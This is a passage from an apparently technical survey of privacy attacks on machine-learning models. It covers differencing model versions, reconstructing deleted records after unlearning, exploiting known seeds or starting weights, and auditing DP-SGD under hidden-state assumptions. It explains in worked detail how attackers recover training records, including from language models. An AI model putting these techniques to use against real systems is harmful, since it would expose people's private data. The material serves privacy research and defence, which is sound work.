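Language models give an attacker more to compare, because they assign a probability to every possible next word. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, assumed an attacker who can enter any text into both versions and read all these probabilities. Write p for the old version's probabilities and p′ for the new version's. The differential score of a phrase w₁…wₙ is

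Σ [p′(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) − p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)], summed over the words of the phrase

If an update raises the probability of a phrase's first word from 0.1 to 0.7 and that of its second word, given the first, from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The maximum score is the number of words in the phrase. A relative version divides each increase by the old probability, which gives 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 here. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that the relative score is less affected by random differences between separately trained models.

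The attacker can search for the phrase without guessing it first. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, too many to score, so the attack uses beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring beginnings, extends each by every possible word, and again keeps the best. The search may drop a phrase that contains a common word such as "the", because that word is about equally likely in both versions of the model and adds almost nothing to the score. For the sentence "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", the attacker had to supply the first five words before the search ranked it near the top.

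Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues measured the leak by planting five-word phrases, called canaries, in 20 million words of Reddit comments and retraining the model from scratch. One canary, "NASA used deadly carbon devices", mixes common and rare words. It scored 0.23 out of 5 when inserted five times and 3.04 when inserted fifty times. A phrase made only of rare words scored 2.83 when inserted five times.

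They also retrained the model on Reddit comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle East politics. The sentence "Turkey searched an American plane" occurs six times in the messages and never in the comments. When given the word "Turkey", the comparison of the old and new versions ranked this sentence second among all the phrases it found. A search using only the new version did not return it in the top 10,000.

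Other high-scoring phrases, such as "partition of northern Israel", never occur in the messages. These phrases reveal the topic of the new text, which may be sensitive if the text is a company's emails, but Jagielski and colleagues object that such a result doesn't distinguish a privacy violation from a model adapting to a new topic. The canaries and the sentence about the plane are better evidence that particular passages leak.

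### Confidence scores and sequences of updates

Jagielski and colleagues returned to membership inference and asked whether a record was in the update or was a fresh record from the same population. An obvious approach is to get a yes-or-no answer from each version and combine the two. They proved that this gains nothing over using the new version alone. In the simplest case, the answer is whether the version classifies the record correctly. Suppose the attacker tests 100 records from the update and 100 non-members. The old version trained on neither group and classifies 80 of each correctly:

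| Old version | New version | Update records | Non-members | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 78 | 76 | Member |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 3 | Member |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 4 | Non-member |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 17 | Non-member |

The best guess in every row depends only on the new version. The proof holds whenever the old version is equally accurate on update records and non-members, and the new version is more accurate on update records, both among records the old version got right and among those it got wrong.

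Confidence scores contain information that these answers leave out. Suppose the old version gave the correct label a probability of 0.94 on one record and 0.6 on another, and the new version gives it 0.95 on both. Both versions classify both records correctly, but the jump from 0.6 to 0.95 suggests that the update included the second record.

The attack therefore scores the record under each version, for example by its loss, and takes either the difference or the ratio of the two scores. The better choice depends on the loss function. After one gradient step on a record, a squared-distance loss falls by a fixed proportion, which the ratio detects exactly, while a plain distance falls by a fixed amount, which the difference detects. In the experiments, the ratio was more often the better choice. Either one needs only one shadow model, to set the threshold.

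The attack was tested on a classifier of clothing pictures trained on 1,000 images. After an update of 10 images, it reached 79% accuracy, compared with 52% for the best attack on the new version alone. With an update of 320 images, accuracy fell to 70%. In a variant that also trained on the old data, the attack used a stricter threshold and found about a quarter of the images in the 10-image update, and 86% of the records it flagged were in that update. With equal numbers of members and non-members, that implies a false-positive rate of roughly 4%, far above the 0.1% at which Carlini and colleagues compare attacks.

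Updates often respond to a change in the data, and that change also affects how much the update leaks. Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier to separate animals from vehicles, then updated it with 50 images drawn partly or wholly from new kinds of animals and vehicles. Non-members came from the same new mixture, so the attacker could not succeed just by recognising the new kinds. When birds replaced cats and cars replaced aeroplanes, raising the share of new kinds from 20% to 100% increased attack accuracy from 56% to 69%. With a milder change, from cats to dogs and cars to trucks, accuracy fell from 69% to 56%. They attribute the difference to overfitting, since a model that performs badly on the new data has to change a lot to fit a few examples.

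A longer series of model versions also shows when a record was added. In a medical dataset, this timing could indicate when a patient fell ill. After eight updates to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack correctly identified both whether a record was in the training data and which update added it 38% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing.

### Deleting a record can expose it

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people demand that a company delete their data. Researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for removing a record's influence from a model. The most thorough method is to retrain without the record. This again produces two versions that differ by known steps, but here the older one was trained on the extra data.

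Chen and colleagues trained models on 5,000 records, deleted one record and retrained from scratch. Their attacker queries both versions with a candidate record and gives the two sets of probabilities, or the difference between them, to a classifier trained on shadow models. The table compares this attack with ordinary membership inference on the original version. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

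| Model and data | AUC with the original version only | AUC with both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, location check-ins | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Decision tree, census records | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.50 | 0.51 |

For the first two models, the record was practically undetectable until its owner asked for its deletion. The digit classifier hardly leaked. Chen and colleagues found that the records that stayed in the data lost a little privacy, with an AUC below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also queries both versions, presents a stronger attack on these retained records, and reports that unlearning significantly increases their exposure.

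Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that an attacker with the weights of both versions can recover the deleted record's content. Their argument starts from linear regression. Let β⁺ be the weights fitted with the record and β⁻ those fitted without it. Fitting with all the data means solving

Cβ⁺ = b

where C is a matrix that describes how the features vary together, and b adds up every record multiplied by its label. Deleting a record x with label y removes xxᵀ from C and y·x from b:

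(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = b − y·x

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻) · x

The right-hand side is the deleted record multiplied by one number, the retrained model's error on that record. Regression models usually include a constant feature equal to 1, so the last entry on the right is that error, and dividing by it recovers the record. The same division recovers an input from the gradients of a linear layer.

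For example, take three records with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and labels 1, 2 and 6. The best-fitting line has slope 2.5 and intercept 0.5. Without the third record, the slope and intercept are both 1. The difference in weights is (1.5, −0.5), and multiplying it by C, whose rows are (5, 3) and (3, 3), gives (6, 3). The third record's input was therefore 6/3 = 2. The retrained model predicts 3 for that input, which is too low by 3, the second entry of the product, so the label was 6.

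A real attacker doesn't know C but can estimate it from public data of the same kind. With this estimate, Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records almost perfectly from models that predict income from US census survey data. On the same tasks, LiRA did little better than guessing when it used 64 shadow models and only one version of the model.

For other models the calculation is approximate. The attacker multiplies the change in weights by an estimate of the loss function's curvature, which gives roughly the deleted record's gradient, and then inverts this gradient to recover the record. This produced recognisable CIFAR-10 images from a classifier trained on fixed random features. The attack also applies when a developer retrains only the last layer of a pretrained network. It works even when the model is fully retrained after a deletion, as Bertran and colleagues did each time. They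 contrast this with *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024), which targets the content of deleted records in deep networks but, by their description, attacks particular approximations to unlearning.

The canary experiments of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues already cover exact deletion for language models, because retraining without a user's messages produces the same pair of models in the opposite order. Replacing the old version may not prevent the attack, because some users update late and others keep copies. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues left open whether approximate deletion methods, which adjust the weights instead of retraining, leak in the same way. In December 2025, *Dual-View Inference Attack* still covered only image classifiers and listed natural language as future work.

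### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update with 320 records instead of 10 (Jagielski and colleagues) | Attack accuracy | 79% | 70% |
| Delete ten records at once instead of one (Chen and colleagues) | AUC | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Retrain from scratch instead of continuing on private text only (Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues) | Relative score of one private phrase | 215 | 22 |
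| Train further on public text before release (Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues) | Canary score, out of 5 | 3.27 | 0.26 |
| Return only the predicted label (Chen and colleagues) | AUC | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| DP-SGD with ε = 4.64 (Chen and colleagues) | AUC | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| DP-SGD with ε = 5 (Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues) | Canary score, out of 5 | 3.94 | 0.0005 |

Larger batches delay new data and deletion requests, and they help only if the additional records obscure the sensitive ones. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues retrained with varying amounts of extra public text, the canary's score stayed at about 3.03, presumably because ordinary comments don't change the probability of an unusual phrase.

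Retraining on all the data takes extra computation, and its benefit depends on the size of the update. For small updates, Jagielski and colleagues generally found that training on old and new data together leaked less than training on the new data alone. For large updates to the CIFAR-10 classifier, it leaked more. They advise developers to run the attack on their own system before choosing a method. A further round of training on public text relies on the model forgetting earlier data, and works only if the intermediate version stays private.

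Limiting a model's output is easy but unreliable as a defense. Returning only the highest probability barely affected Chen and colleagues' attack, whose AUC stayed around 0.95 on the logistic regression model. Returning only labels worked, but they note that other researchers can largely reconstruct the probabilities by querying many variations of an input. For language models, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that showing only the few most likely next words reduced the leak without making the suggestions less useful. None of these limits affects an attacker who has the model's weights, like the one Bertran and colleagues assume.

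Differential privacy covers such an attacker. If the company retrains from scratch without the deleted record, the new version contains nothing about that record, so comparing the two versions can't weaken the guarantee of ε that the original model gave it. Records that stay in the data contribute to both versions, so their privacy losses add up. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy as a defence but did not test it.

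The loss of accuracy was large in the one case with figures. Training with ε = 5 cut a small language model's accuracy at predicting the next word from about 23% to 12%, and the model mainly produced the most common words. Even ε = 111, which guarantees almost no privacy, left accuracy at 13%. The model was trained on only 900,000 words, so other models may lose less.

Jagielski and colleagues used their attack to audit DP-SGD. When models were updated on new data alone, the measured leakage was within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the guaranteed limit, whereas earlier audits of single models had found gaps of 5 to 10. The guarantee covers single records, so for all k records in an update together it weakens from ε to kε. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that a model that revealed nothing about its update as a whole could not be much better than the version it replaced.

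## What an attacker gains from knowing the seed or the starting weights (2020–2022)

Two networks trained on the same data from different seeds end up with different weights, which is one reason comparing model versions gives imprecise results. An attacker who knows the seed can remove this difference, because training on the same dataset then produces the same weights. The attacker can train on a guessed dataset and check whether the resulting weights match the model's.

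A seed can fix the starting weights, the data order and the noise in DP-SGD. It can also fix the small random changes that many programs make during training, such as dropout or the cropping and flipping of images (data augmentation). Some programs derive all of these from one seed, and others use a separate seed for each.

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) lists several ways an outsider can learn the seed or the starting weights. Developers sometimes include the seed in published code. If a model is fine-tuned from a public one or trained by federated learning, the attacker can know the starting weights but not the seed, so the data order and any noise remain unknown.

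### Replaying a training run

Suppose the attacker has the released weights and knows the training program, every random choice in the run and all the records except one, for which he has two candidates. He trains a model with each candidate and checks which model's weights match the released ones. Balle and colleagues call this a trivial strategy when training is deterministic. Unlike LiRA, it needs no statistics, and it works on ordinary records as well as unusual ones, provided the two candidates lead to different weights.

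The attacker can use the same procedure to reconstruct data by testing more candidates. If the attacker knows everything in a patient's record except the diagnosis, and there are 100 possible diagnosis codes, 100 training runs are enough to recover the diagnosis. This doesn't work for whole pictures, because even a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions.

The attack also depends on knowing the other records. If the attacker is missing five records and each has 100 candidates, they have to try ten billion combinations. Balle and colleagues describe their informed attacker, who knows all records but one, as powerful but unrealistic. They study this attacker because the definition of differential privacy implicitly assumes the same one, and because a defence that works against this attacker also works against weaker ones.

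Even with every seed fixed, a second run may not reproduce the first exactly. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding matters. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when the computer adds from left to right and 0.6 when it adds the last two numbers first. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. The models that Balle and colleagues trained differed slightly for this reason, so the attacker has to look for the closest match instead of an identical one. Finding the closest match was enough for small networks, but rounding differences can grow over a long run.

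Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, worked out how accurate any membership test must be for an attacker to reconstruct training records by running it over a list of candidates. In their setting, the n training records come from a known list of n²/δ candidates, where δ is a small acceptable probability of failure. The list has to be this long so that the training set is unlikely to contain the same candidate twice. The attacker tests every candidate and keeps those the test flags. If the test finds a share q of the members and its false-positive rate is at most on the order of δ²/n², the attacker will very probably keep only training records, about q·n of them on average.

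For 1,000 training records and δ = 0.01, the list has 100 million candidates, so the test can wrongly flag no more than about one non-member in ten billion. At the rates LiRA achieved on CIFAR-10, 8.4% true positives at 0.1% false positives, the attacker would flag about 84 training records along with about 100,000 non-members. Replaying the training exactly produces almost no false positives, but the attacker needs the other training records to do it.

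The attacker in this theorem also designs the distribution the data come from. The theorem therefore shows that some datasets can be reconstructed, but doesn't describe an attack on existing data such as a hospital's records. For a standard problem of estimating a mean, Levi and Dagan prove that any algorithm that is accurate on every distribution, and uses about as few records as the task allows, exposes a constant fraction of its training set on some distribution.

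### Inferring the missing record from the weights

For linear and logistic regression, an informed attacker doesn't need the seed. These models usually have a single best set of weights, and training to completion reaches it from any starting point. At those weights, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so the gradient of the record the attacker doesn't know is minus the sum of the others. Balle and colleagues proved that this determines the record exactly.

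The line with slope 2.5 and intercept 0.5 again best fits the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 1, 2 and 6. Suppose the attacker knows this line but only the first two records. For these the line predicts 0.5 and 3, so its errors are −0.5 and 1, which add up to 0.5. The errors multiplied by the inputs add up to 1. Both sums must be zero over all three records, so the missing record contributes −0.5 to the first and −1 to the second. Dividing −1 by −0.5 gives its input, 2. The line predicts 5.5 there, which is too low by 0.5, so the label is 6. This attacker needs all the other records but only one version of the model, whereas Bertran and colleagues needed two versions to recover deleted records.

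A neural network can settle in many different places, and the seed affects which one it reaches. Balle and colleagues therefore trained a second network to work backwards from weights to a record:

1. Collect images similar to the missing one. For each, train a shadow model on the known records plus that image, from the same starting weights as the target model.
2. Train a reconstructor network that takes a shadow model's weights as input and returns the image that was added.
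3. Give the reconstructor the released weights.

The main test used MNIST handwritten digits. The target was a network with about 8,000 weights, trained on 10,000 known images and one unknown image. Every training step used the whole dataset, so there was no random data order. The researchers repeated the attack for 1,000 unknown images and used the most similar image the attacker already had as a baseline. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel for this test and for a larger network on CIFAR-10.

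| Source of the guess | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor, known starting weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Most similar image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstructor, unknown random starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack clearly extracted new information from the model when the attacker knew the starting weights. Without them, its guesses were three times as far from the target image as an image the attacker already had. Balle and colleagues then trained 500 shadow models from different starting weights for each of 10,000 images, but this did not improve the result.

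Balle and colleagues also tested whether trained models contain the information needed to reconstruct an image, by training many models with a particular image and many without it. When all the models shared their starting weights, the losses on that image separated the two groups perfectly, but when the starting weights varied, the losses overlapped almost completely. They suggest that reconstruction may be impossible when the starting weights vary, but the evidence is limited because the loss is a single number, and an attacker with the released model can examine thousands of weights.

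The data order mattered less than the starting weights. When training used random batches and the attacker knew their order, the attack worked even with small batches. It also worked without knowledge of the order if the learning rate was small, but larger learning rates made the shadow models converge to different solutions, and the reconstructor could no longer learn a consistent pattern.

Some other restrictions barely affected the attack. It worked on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew 50,000 other records instead of 5,000, and an attacker who saw only the model's outputs on a few hundred images still beat the yardstick on both datasets. But these networks used a smooth activation function, and with the common ReLU, the error on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.0324, worse than the yardstick. Reconstructions were also less faithful when the known starting point was an almost fully trained model, which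 matters for fine-tuning from a public base model.

Differential privacy stopped the attack even at large values of ε, with almost no loss of accuracy. Balle and colleagues explain this with a bound. If the attacker's best guess before seeing the model is close enough to the record with probability κ, his chance of success after seeing a model trained with ε-differential privacy is at most κ·e^ε. When κ is one in a million, ε = 8 limits that chance to about 0.3%. The same ε gives no useful limit on membership inference at low false-positive rates. The bound also weakens as the attacker's prior knowledge grows. If he has narrowed the record down to two equally likely candidates, κ is one half and ε = 8 guarantees no protection.

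### Starting weights in privacy audits

Two years earlier, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) had noticed a similar effect when they audited DP-SGD in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They replaced between one and eight training records with copies of a canary, chosen so that its gradient would stand out even after clipping. They trained 500 models with the canary and 500 without, and calculated a lower bound on ε from how reliably they could tell the two groups apart. With that many runs, the bound can't exceed 4.54, even if they classify every model correctly.

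The next table gives their bounds for a small network that classifies pictures as T-shirts or trousers, with a clipping limit of 1. The columns differ in how much the starting weights vary between runs.

| ε guaranteed by the noise | Same starting weights | Half the usual variation | Usual variation | Twice the usual variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
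| No noise, so no guarantee | 4.54 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Without noise, the audit was perfect when every run started from the same weights and detected very little when the starting weights varied in the usual way. All the models were 96% to 98% accurate, so the variation did not make them less useful. Varying the starting weights had a much smaller effect on the audit of a model of customers' purchases, where the bound without noise was still 3.08 with the usual variation. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea attribute this to more training, a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, all of which reduce the influence of the starting point.

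A developer can't count the variation from random starting weights towards a privacy guarantee, because existing proofs for DP-SGD hold for any starting weights and don't give a stronger guarantee for random ones. This is why Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, deliberately choose the worst starting weights. Some audits also work despite this variation. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), an audit that planted gradients instead of records did equally well on CIFAR-10 whether or not the auditor knew the starting weights. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites random starting weights as a way to lower measured leakage, but cautions that such measurements don't guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

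### Solving for many records at once

The final weights minus the starting weights give the sum of all the updates in the run. This sum is usually hard to interpret because the weights keep changing, but in a very wide network each weight moves so little that the gradient of the network's output f at a given record stays almost constant. The total change is then roughly a weighted sum with one gradient per training record:

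θ_final − θ_start ≈ Σ aᵢ · ∇f(θ, xᵢ)

The number aᵢ accumulates the network's errors on record i over all the steps. The attacker searches for records and multipliers that satisfy the equation, much as they would search for an image in gradient matching. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2023) developed an attack for such networks, and *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes it as using the weights from the start and end of training. The attack's theoretical guarantee assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that all records lie on a sphere.

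The method extends an earlier attack that needs only the final weights, from Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. If a network classifies all its training records correctly and training continues, the weights keep growing, and the starting values matter less and less. For certain two-class networks, theory shows that the direction of the weights settles so that

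θ = Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · ∇f(θ, xᵢ), with every λᵢ at least zero

where the label yᵢ is 1 or −1. Only records on the margin, those that the network classifies least confidently, have a λᵢ above zero, so the attacker can't expect to recover any others.

Haim and colleagues tried this on networks trained on 500 images, either digits labelled odd or even or CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles. They recovered dozens of slightly noisy but recognisable training images. Their training setup was unusual: it used a million passes through the data and very small starting weights in the first layer, which greatly improved the results. They also identified the successful reconstructions by comparing the output with the real training images, which an attacker doesn't have. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extends the attack to more than two classes and reports that weight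 decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes it work from ordinary starting weights.

Haim and colleagues could not explain why the search found real training images, since nothing guarantees that the equation has only one solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that it can have infinitely many. In a two-layer ReLU network, as long as the same units stay active, a record's gradient changes in proportion to the record. The record (2, 3) with multiplier 1 therefore makes the same contribution as (2, 4) and (2, 2) together, each with multiplier ½. The attacker can't tell from the equation whether the training set contained the first record or the other two. If the training data leave some direction of the input space unused, the false records can lie arbitrarily far from the true ones.

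In an experiment with 500 artificial records on a sphere, Refael and colleagues started the search at different distances from the centre. All runs satisfied the equation about equally well, but the recovered records were further from the real ones when the search started at the wrong distance. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images after adding a constant to every pixel. The search recovered only vague features after a shift of 0.5 and nothing after a shift of 5. They suggest a secret shift as a defence, but say an attacker might be able to infer it from the model.

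These results show that an attacker needs some knowledge of the data as well as the equation. An attacker who knows that the records are ordinary photographs usually has such knowledge. Haim and colleagues, for example, restricted pixels to their normal range. The two papers differ on the effect of longer training. Haim and colleagues saw better reconstructions after more passes through the data, whereas Refael and colleagues prove that a network closer to the theoretical limit leaves more room for false solutions. An informed attacker faces much less of this ambiguity because he knows that exactly one record is missing.

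### Knowing the order of the data

Developers of some open language models publish the exact order of the training text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether someone else's model derives from a particular base model. Traces of old training text survive in a model, much as erased writing does on a palimpsest, a reused parchment. The model assigns slightly higher probabilities to passages it saw late in training than to those it saw early.

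The test takes a large sample of training passages, gets the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and measures the rank correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the training run. Because the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no correlation, whatever it was trained on. Subtracting the probabilities that an unrelated reference model assigns to the same passages removes much of the variation due to some passages being easier to predict than others, and cuts the number of queries about tenfold.

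Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo families. In all but six cases, the probability of seeing such a strong correlation by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The test also showed that a widely used Pythia model, supposedly trained on text without duplicates, matched the order of the version with duplicates, which appears to be a documentation error.

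This is a test of a model's origin, despite the word "membership" in the title, and it provides very little information about any single passage. The correlations were between 0.001 and 0.1. Across a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 is about ten standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming evidence about the model's origin, but position explains only a ten-thousandth of the variation between passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues leave the consequences for privacy to future work.

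### The seed behind the privacy noise

A leaked seed does the most damage when it controls the noise in DP-SGD. If only the starting weights become known, the guarantee is unaffected, because it holds for any starting weights. If the attacker learns which records were in each batch, the guarantee weakens, because the accounting relies on his not knowing whether the record was used in a given step. If he knows every random choice, including the noise, nothing remains of it. Training on D then always produces one particular set of weights, and training on D′ normally produces another. Let S contain only the first set. The definition of differential privacy then requires

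1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

which is false for every ε unless δ is 1.

Suppose one coordinate of the noisy gradient sum is 3.7. The attacker uses the seed to regenerate the noise, 1.2, and subtracts it to get 2.5. If the attacker also knows that the other records in the batch contribute 1.9, the remaining record contributes 0.6. Repeating this for every coordinate gives that record's clipped gradient. Clipping shrinks all the entries of a gradient by the same factor, so the division that recovers the input of a linear layer still works.

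For this subtraction, the attacker needs the noisy sum from a single step, which he can calculate from two consecutive checkpoints. If he has only the final model, he can rerun the training with the same noise for each candidate record. Differential privacy defeated Balle and colleagues' attack in experiments, but those results don't apply here because their attacker did not know the noise.

Developers can safely publish the seed for the starting weights only if the noise that protects privacy comes from a separate source. If one seed produces both, an attacker can try possible seeds until one reproduces the published starting weights, then use it to generate the noise. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and people often choose 0 or 42. The default random number generators in machine-learning software are generally built for speed and repeatability. For the noise, developers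 need a cryptographically secure generator, whose next output nobody can feasibly predict from earlier ones, with a long random seed that they never log or save with the checkpoints.

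## Whether hiding intermediate models protects the data (2021–2026)

DP-SGD's guarantee holds even against a full-state attacker, who sees the model after every step, as long as the noise stays secret. Most developers publish only the last model, so they face a hidden-state attacker, who sees none of the earlier ones. If this attacker learns much less, developers could add less noise for the same protection and get more accurate models. Modi and colleagues point out that the best private CIFAR-10 classifiers in a 2022 comparison were right about 60% of the time with a guaranteed ε of about 1, and needed a weaker guarantee, an ε of about 8, to exceed 80%. Non-private classifiers exceed 99%.

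### Adding up the steps

The accounting for DP-SGD relies on composition, the rules for combining the guarantees of several computations on the same data. The simplest rule adds the values of ε, so 100 steps at 0.1 each give a total of 10. Better rules let the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) observed that every existing proof of the better rules assumed an attacker who sees the result of each step, even if those results are never published.

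Suppose training lasts 100 steps, a canary shifts one weight by 1 in every step, and the noise in each step has a standard deviation of 10. The signal-to-noise ratio in a single step is 0.1, which is almost useless to an attacker. The full-state attacker can measure all 100 steps and average them, which raises the ratio by a factor of √100, to 1. The hidden-state attacker sees only the sum of the steps. The canary shifts that sum by 100, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √100 × 10 = 100, so the ratio is also 1 and hiding the intermediate models gives no extra protection in this example.

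Now suppose that each step also multiplies all earlier contributions by 0.9, because training pulls the weight towards a best value. The canary's total shift is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or about 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 23. The hidden-state attacker's ratio falls to about 0.44. The full-state attacker's ratio is still 1, since he can undo the shrinking between each model and the next. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can find 1.8% of members with a ratio of 1 and 0.4% with a ratio of 0.44. With δ at one in 100,000, a standard conversion gives an ε of about 5.3 for the full-state attacker and 2.2 for the hidden-state attacker.

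Hiding the intermediate models gives more protection to a canary that appears only in the first step. The full-state attacker has a ratio of 0.1. If later steps leave earlier contributions unchanged, the added noise lowers the hidden-state attacker's ratio to 0.01 by step 100. If each later step multiplies earlier contributions by 0.9, the ratio falls almost to zero. But if each step multiplies them by 1.1, the ratio levels off at about 0.04, however long training continues. How much hiding the intermediate models helps therefore depends on whether training preserves, shrinks or enlarges a small difference between two runs.

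### Guarantees for convex losses

A loss is convex if its graph never curves downwards, like a bowl or a flat slope. The losses of linear and logistic regression are convex. If the loss is also smooth and the learning rate is small enough, a gradient step never moves two sets of weights further apart. Feldman and colleagues built their proof on this property. Take two runs that differ only in the record used at step t. That step separates their weights by at most 2ηL, where L is the greatest possible length of a gradient. Later steps can't widen the gap, and each adds fresh noise that helps to hide it. For a single pass through n records, one at a time, they proved that the final model satisfies

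Rényi divergence of order α ≤ 2αL² / (σ² · (n + 1 − t))

for the record used at step t. The Rényi divergence measures how much the distribution of final models changes when that record changes, and α sets how much weight unlikely outcomes receive. The last record has only the noise of its own step to protect it, while the bound for the first record is n times smaller. Unlike the usual accounting, this result doesn't need the order of the records to be secret or random.

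A developer can use this by training on private records first and public ones last. For a model with d weights, Feldman and colleagues showed that roughly d public records are enough to make the extra error caused by privacy comparable to ordinary sampling error. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) improved on this for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Each training step on such a loss shrinks differences, as in the example with the factor of 0.9, so about log d additional steps on public data suffice. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' defence, which continues training on public text, follows the same idea, but the theorem doesn't cover their language models because their losses are not convex.

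Training usually makes many passes through the data, and for those the bound still grew with every step. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022), by Ye and Shokri, proved that the total stops growing for strongly convex losses when training uses random batches. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the need for strong convexity. They assumed a smooth convex loss and weights confined to a region of diameter D, and proved that after T steps, up to a constant factor,

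Rényi divergence of order α ≤ (αL² / n²σ²) · min{T, Dn / (Lη)}

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient. While T is small, this is the ordinary composition bound. After Dn/(Lη) steps, the bound stays constant. One record can push two runs apart by only about ηL/n per step on average, so they need about Dn/(Lη) steps to reach opposite ends of the region, which is the maximum distance between them. The proof uses only the last Dn/(Lη) steps and assumes that the two runs start them as far apart as the region allows. It bounds the privacy loss of these steps by composition and shows that their noise also hides the initial distance. Altschuler and Talwar proved a matching lower bound, so for a large range of settings no analysis can improve the result by more than a constant factor.

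The bound on privacy loss may stop growing only late in training. With 10,000 records, a diameter of 1, gradients no longer than 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, it levels off after about 100,000 steps. In batches of 100, that is 1,000 passes through the data, and a developer who stops sooner gains nothing from the levelling off. If the loss is strongly convex, the threshold is about 1/(ηm) steps times a logarithmic factor, where η is the learning rate and m is the minimum curvature. With the same learning rate and an m of 0.1, that is about 100 steps times the logarithmic factor.

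Neural networks have non-convex losses, and two nearby training runs on opposite sides of a ridge in the loss surface move apart. Altschuler and Talwar thought that any extension to such losses, "if even true", would need new techniques. Some results now exist under other restrictions. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) credits Asoodeh and Diaz (2023) with the first step into non-convex losses. Their theorem requires either that the weights stay in a bounded convex region or that training shrinks them strongly at every step. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) proves a bound that stops growing for a method that estimates gradients by comparing losses at nearby weights, again within a bounded region. It also reports that Chien and Li (2025) relaxed the convexity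 and smoothness assumptions for ordinary gradients.

### Audits of neural networks

Without a general theorem, researchers turned to audits. Milad Nasr and others began with full-state attackers, who see every intermediate model. In *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), the auditor also controlled the dataset, the order of the batches and all the training settings, and reached the theoretical ε. The setup was unrealistic because the dataset was empty apart from the canary, and the learning rate was zero in steps that did not use it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) used an ordinary dataset and ordinary settings. Its auditor planted a chosen gradient, measured the leakage of each step separately and combined the steps by composition, which nearly matched the theoretical ε with only two training runs. These results showed that the accounting can't be much improved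 for a full-state attacker.

Hidden-state audits, which see only the final model, found far less leakage. The auditor typically added a mislabeled image to the training data and checked whether the final model's loss on it was unusually low. The gap between the measured and theoretical ε could mean either that hiding the intermediate models protects the data or that the attack was weak.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro narrowed the gap between theoretical and measured ε by choosing worst-case starting weights, which the privacy guarantee allows. At a theoretical ε of 10, their audit used only the final model's output and measured 7.21 on 1,000 MNIST digits and 6.95 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On the full datasets, it measured 6.48 and 4.96.

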